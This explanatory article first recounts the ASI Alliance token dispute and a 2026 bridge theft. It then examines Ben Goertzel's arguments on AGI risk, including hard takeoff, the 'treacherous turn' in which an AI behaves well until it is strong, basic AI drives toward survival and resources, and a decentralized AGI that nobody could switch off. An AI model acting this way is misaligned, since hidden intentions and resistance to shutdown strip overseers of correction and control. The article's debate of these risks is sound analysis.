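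This broke a promise to OCEAN holders, who had no part in the dispute. In March 2024 the partners had told them that they could swap their tokens at a fixed rate whenever they liked, even ten years later. When Ocean left, some 37,000 addresses still held about 270 million OCEAN. Their owners could no longer use the swap, and they risked losing it for good, because a company's directors were in dispute with a foundation and the holders controlled neither organization.

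The argument soon turned to a much larger sum. Bubblemaps (2025), a firm that traces blockchain transactions, reported on October 21 that wallets linked to Ocean had converted 661 million OCEAN to FET. The merger rate gives the amount:

661 million × 0.433226 ≈ 286 million FET

That was nearly half of all the FET reserved for OCEAN holders. By the time Ocean left, holders had converted about 81% of the OCEAN supply (about 1.14 billion tokens), so this treasury accounted for well over half of the conversions.

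Bubblemaps found that the wallets' owners split the FET among many addresses and, by October 14, had sent nearly 270 million FET to the exchange Binance or to a firm that trades privately with large sellers. Hwang (2025) identifies that firm as GSR Markets. Unchained values the original 286 million FET at $191 million and the 270 million transferred at $120 million. These values differ mainly because the price per token is about 67 cents in the first and 44 cents in the second.

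Bubblemaps concluded that Ocean had sold more than $100 million of tokens "supposedly meant for the community". Sheikh wrote that people would call this a "rug pull" if Ocean had done it as a stand-alone project, using the crypto term for when founders sell their tokens and abandon the buyers. He added that this was only his opinion. He offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who had to approve payments from OceanDAO's wallet and show their links to the foundation.

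These are allegations. The blockchain shows that the tokens moved, and people usually send tokens to an exchange to sell them, but the blockchain can't show who was legally entitled to them.

Ocean denied any theft. On October 27 it said that OceanDAO, by then renamed Ocean Expeditions, had never been a party to the merger agreement and that the tokens were its property. TodayOnChain's *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* describes Ocean Expeditions as an independent trust in the Cayman Islands, which Ocean's side set up in June 2025. On October 28 Pon rejected Sheikh's claim that splitting the treasury among 30 wallets was wrong.

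Ocean's reply has some merit. Under the merger's public terms, every treasury stayed with its existing owner, and any holder of OCEAN could convert it to FET. If the DAO was an ordinary holder, it could sell its FET like anyone else. But Ocean doesn't explain in its reply why a fund described as the community's should be sold in this way, or what the community got for it. The trust's independence is also hard to assess while outsiders don't know who controls its wallet, and the trust was only four months old when Ocean left the alliance.

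A settlement seemed close on October 24, 2025, when the crypto news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET, but the dispute went to court. *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (case 1:25-cv-09210) is a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. It is dated November 4, 2025 and assigned to Judge Dale E. Ho. The plaintiffs accuse Ocean's founders and an associated crypto organization of conspiring to extract over $100 million from the alliance.

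In February 2026, the defendants argued that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over people based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). This argument doesn't address who owned the tokens, but it does show a practical problem with DAOs. Someone who thinks a DAO has cheated them may not know where to sue, because it may lack the registered location that a company has.

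### The September 2026 theft

On September 19–20, 2026, an attacker robbed Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026), which draws on an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, reports that the attacker first took 8.7 million FET from a Fetch.ai bridge and created 400 million NuNet tokens. A few hours later, the attacker used SingularityNET's bridge to create 900 million AGIX, 500 million Cogito tokens and 500 million tokens of World Mobile, a telecoms project.

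This kind of bridge moves a token from one blockchain to another. Normally, it locks or destroys tokens on the first chain and creates the same number on the second, so the total stays the same. The second chain can't read the first chain's records directly, so it relies on a signed message from the bridge's operator. Anyone who can produce a valid signature can create tokens on the second chain without locking or destroying any on the first.

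Rekt, a site that covers crypto thefts, reported that the attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud computers and that valid bridge signatures authorized the new AGIX, Cogito and World Mobile tokens. The bridge software worked as designed and accepted requests signed with the right keys. Hacken (2024), a security company, had audited a SingularityNET bridge two years earlier and noted that its token contract had no limit on supply. It also found that the developers' tests did not cover cross-chain transactions, although better tests would not have helped much against a thief with valid signatures.

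Reports differ on how many AGIX the attacker created. PeckShield, a security firm, counted 260 million in an alert on September 20, while Toon reported 900 million the next day. The alert covered only the Ethereum blockchain and came out on the day of the attack, so its count was probably early and incomplete. Its figure for the World Mobile token was also lower, at 54 million against 500 million.

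PeckShield valued the attacker's holdings at almost $17 million, but the attacker made far less because there were nowhere near enough buyers for that many tokens, and the price collapsed. The half-billion Cogito tokens sold for $30 in total. The stolen FET was genuine and brought in about $1.2 million, while the four counterfeit tokens brought in about $420,000. The attacker also took nearly $290,000 from a contract used for payroll and emptied 16 wallets, at least four of which Bitquery had earlier linked to SingularityNET or NuNet staff. Toon puts the attacker's total proceeds at about $2.25 million, and Rekt puts them at $2.29 million before costs.

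The thief sold the FET, the partners' common token, for roughly 14 cents apiece, about 95% less than the valuation at which they had announced their merger.

The loss was small for a crypto theft, but how it happened matters for SingularityNET's claim to be decentralized. Creating AGIX required a few keys, not a vote of the holders, and the attacker used those keys after breaking into one organization's computers. At the merger rate, 900 million AGIX equals 390 million FET, or about 15% of the supply the partners had planned for the whole alliance. The thief could not cash in tokens on that scale, but the value of ordinary holders' AGIX still collapsed.

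### Who holds power now

ASI Alliance's *Team* page listed four people in April 2026: Goertzel as chief executive, Sheikh as chairman, Matt Hawkins of CUDOS, and Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, as a director. Goertzel also remained chief executive and chief scientist of SingularityNET. Ocean has no directors left, although the alliance's *Leadership and Governance* page still named Pon and McConaghy as Ocean's representatives after the exit.

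Goertzel's position is strongest inside SingularityNET, which pays for much of the work on Hyperon. In the alliance he needs Sheikh's cooperation, because the common currency is still Fetch.ai's original token under a new name, and Fetch.ai managed the bridge that OCEAN holders depended on. ASI:Chain, which has not launched yet, could give Goertzel somewhat more influence, because its programs are to be written in MeTTa, Hyperon's language, and the people who know MeTTa best work with him.

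Token holders have the least say. They voted on the merger in 2024, after the founders had negotiated it and set the rates. The board did not ask them before it stopped the OCEAN swaps, and it suggested a vote only on what to do with the leftover FET. The people with the signing keys can do more, and do it faster, than token holders can by voting. When Toon wrote about the theft, most of those keys had not changed.

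## What does Goertzel say about AGI risk, and does his case for decentralization hold?

Goertzel agrees that AGI could wipe out humanity. He has argued since 2010 that it probably won't, and that the safest course is to build it in the open with as many people involved as possible.

### Cosmism and the Singularity Institute

In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel set out a philosophy that values life, joy, growth and discovery wherever they occur in the universe and gives no special place to human beings in their present form. The book was published by the press of Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired at the time. Humanity+ is a transhumanist organization, meaning it promotes using technology to overcome human biological limits.

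Goertzel has never been a pure cosmist. In 2010 he hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" but also wanted people to be able to stay human if they preferred. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he admits to mixed feelings about his friend Dan Faggella's idea that a sufficiently worthy machine should replace us. As a cosmist he sees the appeal, but he is also a father and grandfather who is very attached to the species. When he argues about risk, he counts forced extinction as a catastrophe even if the successor is magnificent, so his dispute with people who fear AGI is mostly about facts.

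That dispute began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky visited Webmind that year and urged the company to stop, or at least think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that during the visit Yudkowsky also showed off a programming language he was designing to build AGI himself.

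The institute began supporting OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel became the institute's director of research while that support lasted, and OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The support dwindled after the leadership changed, and by October 2010 he had given up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In 2025 he placed the job in the "early aughts" and said it had ended in friendly disagreement over fundamentals. His 2010 account is probably more accurate on the date, since he wrote it soon after the events and tied the job to the OpenCog funding.

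### The Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, also published. Readers of his blog had been telling him that his work might kill everybody. The Scary Idea is his name for the claim that AGI built without a proof of safety would very probably destroy humanity. He couldn't find a careful argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from the institute's writings and his conversations with its supporters:

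1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it rapidly improves itself and people can't stop it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a system without a proof of safety will very probably produce one that doesn't respect our right to exist.

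Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible, but he later pointed out that nobody will build AGI by picking a mind at random, because people will design and teach it. Yudkowsky's side can answer that this helps only if the designers know what they're doing, since a badly designed mind could still be dangerous.

Goertzel replied that human values have changed over the centuries and already take many forms, so they must be fairly robust. But Yudkowsky calls values fragile because leaving out even one could ruin the outcome. For example, a machine with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. History doesn't test this, because the people whose values changed all had human brains and could get bored. Goertzel had a better reply in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name.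 He argued that the danger is greatest for a machine that follows a short written goal, and that a machine could instead absorb values from its dealings with people. He admitted that it might still learn the wrong lessons.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had plainly matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. That would leave time to study early systems. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a direct objection to this, because a weak AI has good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough not to. Goertzel wanted researchers to look for such turns in less capable systems. This is worth doing, but if they found none, the result would be hard to trust, since an AI that planned to turn later would also behave well in the test.

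Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would likely end. His main complaint was that the institute's supporters went from "possible" to "highly likely" without an argument. He was right about that, but their practical advice doesn't need such a strong claim. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would be enough reason to put safety first, unless waiting would also do great harm. Goertzel thinks it would, because people are dying of diseases that AGI could cure and other technologies are becoming more dangerous. He conceded in 2015 that a delay of a few centuries might matter little to humanity as a whole, but said it would matter a great deal to him.

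He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof the institute wanted. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly to humans" into a mathematical goal, and any proof about a physical machine would rest on laws of physics that scientists may revise. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power. He proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on.

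Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, debated him in writing in 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began with beliefs they shared, such as that technology can prevent involuntary death. In April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), they argued about Steve Omohundro's theory of "basic AI drives", which holds that almost any advanced AI will try to survive and gather resources because these help with almost any goal. Goertzel thought this applied only to AIs competing with one another. Muehlhauser replied that the argument never depended on competition. He was right, because a machine whose goal is to prove theorems can use more computers whether or not it has rivals.

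Muehlhauser and Goertzel also discussed a machine that aims only to make as many Mickey Mouses as possible. Goertzel thought it very unlikely that a superintelligent mind would organize itself around such a stupid goal. Readers of their dialogue on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One argued that anyone who thinks great intelligence tells us something about a machine's goals has to defend that claim. Another sided with Goertzel, arguing that evolution tends to favour cooperation over arbitrary goals.

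### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had his own proposal for slowing things down. He described it in a magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), and then in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Nanny would watch over the world and hold off the Singularity until people understood how to make it go well. In 2011 he gave it these properties:

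- intelligence somewhat above ours, perhaps by as much as ours is above that of apes;
- access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and off;
- control of a huge number of robots, and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and building systems;
- a design that makes it choose whatever action it calculates will best serve its explicit goals;
- strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
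- orders to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to block any technology that threatens its ability to do its job;
- orders to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, and to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The 2012 paper also considers a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity for ever.

He reasoned that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity.

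This is a strange proposal from someone who writes in the same article that he hates bosses and bureaucracies. He called the Nanny "odious" but defended it as a necessary evil, like government. But people can vote out or overthrow a government. To the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny was switched on, he answered only "Oops." In a 2015 paper he conceded that the Nanny would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one. In the same paper he criticized Bostrom for suggesting that an international project might isolate its AGI scientists and watch them closely, even though the Nanny would watch everybody. Goertzel wanted the Nanny built through an open, democratic process, but its rule would still be just as centralized.

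The Nanny is easier to reconcile with his doubts about provable safety. Those doubts were mainly about machines that radically rewrite themselves, which the Nanny wouldn't do, and he never claimed it would be risk-free. Even so, it would have to keep its goals for two centuries while running most of the world. It would also have to work out what most people would oppose if they knew what it knew. This second task resembles Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a plan for an AI to work out what humanity would want if wiser and better informed. Goertzel had called that plan "incredibly infeasible" the year before.

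### The argument with Bostrom

In 2010 Goertzel listed Bostrom among the serious thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. Five years later he said *Superintelligence* presented the same idea more rigorously, but with no stronger arguments.

Goertzel objected most to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He replied that many things are possible in principle, including your head spontaneously turning into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He cared about which goals very intelligent machines will have in practice, after developing among people. Bostrom's defenders can accept all of this. The thesis is meant to counter the assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous must also be wise enough to be kind, and it doesn't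 imply that every goal is equally likely.

In 2025 Goertzel offered some evidence that intelligence and kindness go together. He said that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, that humans care about more kinds of creature than other mammals do, and that developers can influence the values of large language models through training. The comparison with animals is weak, because mammals also raise their young and many live in groups, which could explain their compassion instead. The evidence from language models counts against his claim, because if training can change a model's values, a developer with bad aims could train in bad ones.

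Goertzel also doubts that a superintelligence would pursue one narrow goal forever. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps revising its goals as it grows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised a similar doubt, calling the idea that AI would be single-minded a hidden assumption. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, replied that the idea is "a carefully argued conclusion".

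Goertzel's concessions to Bostrom damage his position more than any of these replies do. He agreed that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that people would find its path very hard to predict, and that a machine free to modify itself would probably abandon the goals it started with. He partly agreed that it would end up with goals that had little to do with human values. He rejected only the last step, that this would probably kill everyone.

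But a good upbringing is much less reassuring if the machine will probably abandon its first goals. Goertzel expects its values to develop out of ours, roughly as modern values developed out of those of cavemen. He also suggests that a superintelligence might go somewhere else and leave us alone, since humans haven't made ants obsolete. People have, however, wiped out many larger animals whose land they wanted. And in his account of a struggle between superintelligences, the winners care only about creating the most powerful successors, which gives us little reason to expect them to be gentle with us.

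### The case for open, decentralized AGI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave reasons for developing AGI in public, though they called their preference intuitive and didn't try to prove it. Together with Goertzel's later essays, their case comes down to four premises:

1. A small group that controls AGI may abuse its power, and somebody else may take that power from it.
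2. Outsiders find more flaws in a system when they can inspect it.
3. An AGI that learns from many kinds of people will acquire better values than one that serves a company or an army.
4. Governments can't enforce a ban, so somebody will build AGI anyway.

He concludes that well-meaning people should build it openly, and soon.

The nine ways are mostly advice on raising an AGI well. Builders should give it the capacity for several kinds of ethical learning, teach it in stages, give it stable goals, and keep its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They should connect it to the "Global Brain" of people and computers, look for agreement between people with different views, create a community of AGIs that support each other, and develop ethical theory alongside the software. The ninth way is to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before careless groups have enough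 infrastructure to build it by brute force. A closed laboratory could follow most of this advice, so the advice does little to show that openness is safer.

**Concentrated power.** Goertzel and Pitt point out that a secret project's leaders can be corrupted, outsiders can seize it by force, and members can defect. These are good reasons to distrust a closed laboratory. But on a blockchain network where votes depend on tokens, the richest holders can become a new small group in control. Goertzel proposes weighting votes by reputation as well as tokens and setting constitutional limits on what the network may do, but he calls capture by the rich an unsolved problem. His own organizations illustrate the problem, since the ASI Alliance's directors stopped the OCEAN swaps without asking token holders.

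Programmers can find bugs in ordinary open-source software by reading the code, but a neural network's code doesn't show what the network has learned. Goertzel's answer is Hyperon, whose logical reasoning people can read step by step. That helps only with the part of the system that uses logic, and his OmegaClaw agents also contain a large language model.

Openness also helps people with bad intentions. Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that terrorists rarely have the skills to turn public knowledge into working technology. That was reasonable then, but a capable AI can supply the missing skills. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei fears that AI could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and that an outbreak would spread faster than anyone could organize a defence. Goertzel now accepts much of this. He writes that an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the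 main network might be able to design a pathogen that kills most of humanity, and that no design makes defence easy in such cases.

Goertzel's newest reply, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026), is to make the most valuable part of the AGI impossible to copy from any one machine. This part is the controller, which chooses the next step of reasoning and which the network would learn from experience in many fields. He would split it up by secret sharing. Suppose three computers share the secret digit 7. The first two get random digits, say 5 and 9, and the third gets 3, because 5 + 9 + 3 = 17, which ends in 7. Any two of these digits reveal nothing about the secret, since the missing one could be anything. Computers can also calculate with such shares. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own two shares, and neither number is revealed to any of them. In Goertzel's network,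 a large enough group of machines would work out the next step together without ever putting the whole controller in one place.

He wants a network W for which Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W). Cap(W) is what the whole network can do, Fork(W) is the most a thief with a given budget could do with stolen parts, and θ is the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe. He has only begun to work out the mathematics, and he lists several gaps. A thief could train an imitation on the network's answers, create fake members to gain a majority, or strike early, before the network has learned much worth protecting. An authorized group could also use the network for something terrible.

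The scheme mainly protects skill at reasoning across many fields, but someone making a pathogen may need only biology. It also hides the controller from honest inspectors as well as thieves, which weakens the argument that a system is safer when many people can inspect it. Goertzel plans audits that would reveal selected information, but people would have to trust the auditing system instead of inspecting the controller themselves.

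Goertzel is right that a system built to maximize profit or win wars starts with poor aims. Broad participation might produce better ones, but people disagree deeply about values. In 2012 he and Pitt proposed "coherent blended volition", which would combine the essential parts of different views into a whole that the people who hold them could accept. They didn't explain what to do when two groups each consider the other's essential beliefs intolerable.

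If the blend turned out badly, there might be nobody who could switch the system off. Goertzel answers that thousands of independent observers would notice trouble and fix it quickly, much as an immune system does. For the most dangerous tasks, he would also require a large group of machines to agree and people to review the decision. These measures might stop a single harmful action, but they would be much less useful if most of the network ran the same flawed system, because the machines that had to agree would share the flaw.

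Goertzel and Pitt expected any ban on AGI research to fail. They argued that officials wouldn't be able to tell it from ordinary AI research until there was an obvious breakthrough, and then no country would want to fall behind. They added that countries can detect each other's nuclear tests from far away but couldn't detect secret AGI work.

Since then the most powerful AI has moved into enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes AI as getting bigger and more concentrated, with the United States falling behind on models that anyone can download. Goertzel replies that Hyperon will run on ordinary computers, so governments will have no "chokepoint" to monitor. This is a forecast, and Hyperon as a whole has no benchmark score. If he is right, his own project will help make a ban unworkable, so he can't treat the failure of bans as just a fact others must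 accept. Another serious competitor, even a well-intentioned one, would also add to the race.

### His position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building superhuman AI, according to the summary in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Goertzel responded that autumn with an essay that, by his own account, largely repeated his 2010 one. He accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. One of his readers pointed out that the book's claim covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel doesn't think scaled-up language models will lead to AGI, so he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this point than his essay suggests.

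On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, but the White House pushed back and Beijing called it fearmongering. That reaction fits Goertzel's prediction that governments won't agree to a pause. Two days later, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that the risks were real and that companies were proceeding without enough care, but he thought the sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism.

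He explains the mixture by arguing that evolution left people torn between serving themselves and serving their group, and that they tell themselves flattering stories about how well they balance the two. He thinks evil arises when a person, company or country loses its balance between protecting its identity and going beyond it, usually in a struggle over limited resources. He says he has lost this balance himself more than once. The theory may well explain why a company both warns about AI and races to build it, but a selfish motive doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. Goertzel has an interest here too, since his preferred solution is the network his own organizations are building.

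Since 2010 Goertzel has held that extinction is possible but not especially likely, that nobody can guarantee safety, and that people will learn to make AGI safe by building it. His case for openness has become more careful. He used to treat decentralization as safer in itself, but in 2026 he says its safety depends on seven conditions: whether AGI needs giant computers, whether people can see what it is doing, how suddenly it improves, whether someone can copy it, whether a large network stays ahead of small copies, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether those in charge are competent and well-meaning. In 2012 he and Pitt mentioned that malicious groups might copy open code, and he now has a detailed plan to prevent it.

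Goertzel's views have changed most on whether to pause AGI development. In 2010 he wanted people to study early AGI systems and then decide together what to do next, and he listed a pause as one option. By 2026 he saw AI beginning to improve itself, which is about when his plan called for that decision, but he argued that nobody could enforce a pause. He can reply that today's language models aren't the early AGI he had in mind. But his plan depended on humanity being able to stop if the experiments went badly, and he now lists "unstoppability" as an advantage of a decentralized network.
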